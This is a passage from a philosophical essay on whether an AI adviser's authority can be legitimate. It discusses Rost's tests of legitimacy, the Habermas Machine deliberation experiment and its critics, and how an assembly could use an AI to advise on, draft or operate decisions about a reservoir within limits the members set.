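Rost considers the objection that the tests decide the result in advance, since they come from theories that require citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and algorithmic sentencing badly. This shows that an institution can pass, but every institution in the comparison depends on humans whose abilities other humans can match, so a test might sort these sensibly and still be unfair to anything else. Rost also admits the theories' commitments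 and asks in each case whether the fault lies with the arrangement or the theory. Rost concludes that we need new theory for legitimacy and non-domination.

That conclusion seems too cautious about some of the theories. Habermas, Estlund and Lafont ask for reasons because they think people are owed reasons for what they are forced to do, not merely because reasons have always been available. An authority that cannot explain itself still has a duty to explain, just as a man who cannot pay a debt still owes it. Pettit's theory also gives a definite answer, because his standard example of domination is a kindly master. For anyone who accepts these theories, the argument does show that the imagined authority would be illegitimate. But the theories lack an account of what else could justify it.

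For Raz, and for anyone who judges governments by results, the argument shows only that the adviser's authority is unproven, not that it is absent. The adviser might help people act on their own reasons without anyone being able to tell. The weaker conclusion still matters in practice, because the official at the farmer's gate has to show that he has authority.

The tests are too strict in one respect. Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them, yet concedes that existing institutions do not pass them all perfectly. A city that rejected the adviser for failing a test would still have an assembly that does poorly on some of them. People choosing between the two would have to compare how each fails and, above all, whether they could notice and undo the failure.

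### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper in *Science* describing the Habermas Machine, an AI system built for group decisions. Its language model is now several generations old, but its division of labour between people and AI is still instructive.

Participants first privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted several group statements. Another predicted how much each participant would like each draft, and the system chose which ones to show. Participants privately ranked these, and the system combined the rankings to pick a winner. Participants then criticized the winner in writing, the system produced revised statements, and a final ranking picked one of these.

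The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, and the team replicated its findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population. Participants preferred the AI-written statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time. Groups also tended to end up less divided.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the system has little to do with Habermas. The participants never talk to each other. Each writes twice and ranks twice, and nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The designers took Habermas to predict that rational people would agree under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement, and even called consensus "unattainable" in a late article. On this view, a discussion can succeed if people come to understand why they disagree. He adds that the system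 treats its final statement as the end of the matter, whereas democratic decisions and the procedures that produce them should stay open to challenge.

Some of these criticisms go further than the evidence. An AI system generated the experiments' questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. But as Palomo Hernández himself notes, a group could use the same tool on its own questions. He also describes participants' changes of opinion as the machine imposing a potential agreement. But someone who reads a statement containing a neighbour's argument may find the argument good, and we can't tell from the experiments which happened.

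The criticism that nobody has to answer anyone else is much harder to escape, and it is connected to how the system picks its drafts. An early version chose the statement with the highest average predicted approval. Suppose three people would rate one draft 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. The designers reported that the two methods gave similar results, but choosing between them is a political decision about minorities. Both methods select wording that people will approve of rather than the better argument, and approval was a poor sign of soundness in the persuasion experiments.

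Even so, the participants could understand every word of the statements, and any power the system had over them came from the drafts they never saw.

### Advising, drafting and deciding

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could inform a sentence but not determine it. Judges also had to receive written warnings about the program's limitations. Rost notes that this distinction works because a judge can still form her own view of the defendant. If she could not, the score might determine the sentence despite the ruling.

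An AI system could have any of three roles at the reservoir, and the members would need to understand something different in each.

If the adviser only advises, the members don't need its analysis of the groundwater, but they do need a reason of their own for acting on its warning. They might tell the farmers that the adviser has been right about forty similar dams and that they will not accept a one-in-ten chance of drowning the valley. A farmer can dispute both parts by arguing that the other dams were different, or that the city would never take her land for a risk this size if she lived in its centre. For the advice to remain advice, the members must also be able to reject it and know what they would do instead.

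Members need to understand the result more closely when the adviser drafts a law for them. Suppose they ask it to write the law that compensates the farms. They need not know how it found the wording, any more than they would with a human drafter. But they will be the law's authors, so they have to understand what each clause does and be ready to defend it. They should remove any clause that nobody in the assembly can explain, even if the adviser recommends it strongly. A drafter also chooses what to leave out, so the members could ask for several drafts written to different instructions, including one from the farmers, and argue about them together, which the Habermas Machine's participants could not do.

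Some decisions leave no time for either. During a storm, the gates may need to move every few minutes, and the town would flood if the assembly insisted on understanding each movement first. The assembly could let the adviser control the gates within limits it had set, such as a maximum water level and a minimum flow to the farms. The members would then have to understand the limits and how to recognize a breach. Engineers would need a way to take back control of the gates, and the permission should lapse when the rains end. The members could not sensibly hand over the closure itself on these terms, because it involves a choice between the farms and the valley that they have not yet made.

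The hardest case remains a warning, based on reasoning no human can follow, about a kind of failure that has never happened. The members might still decide to lower the water for one season, pay the farmers for the lost harvest and move people out of the houses nearest the dam. They could defend this as caution about a warning they could not judge, and the farmers could argue that it was too much or too little. If the members closed the reservoir for good and told the farmers that the adviser had shown this was necessary, they would be claiming a justification they did not have.
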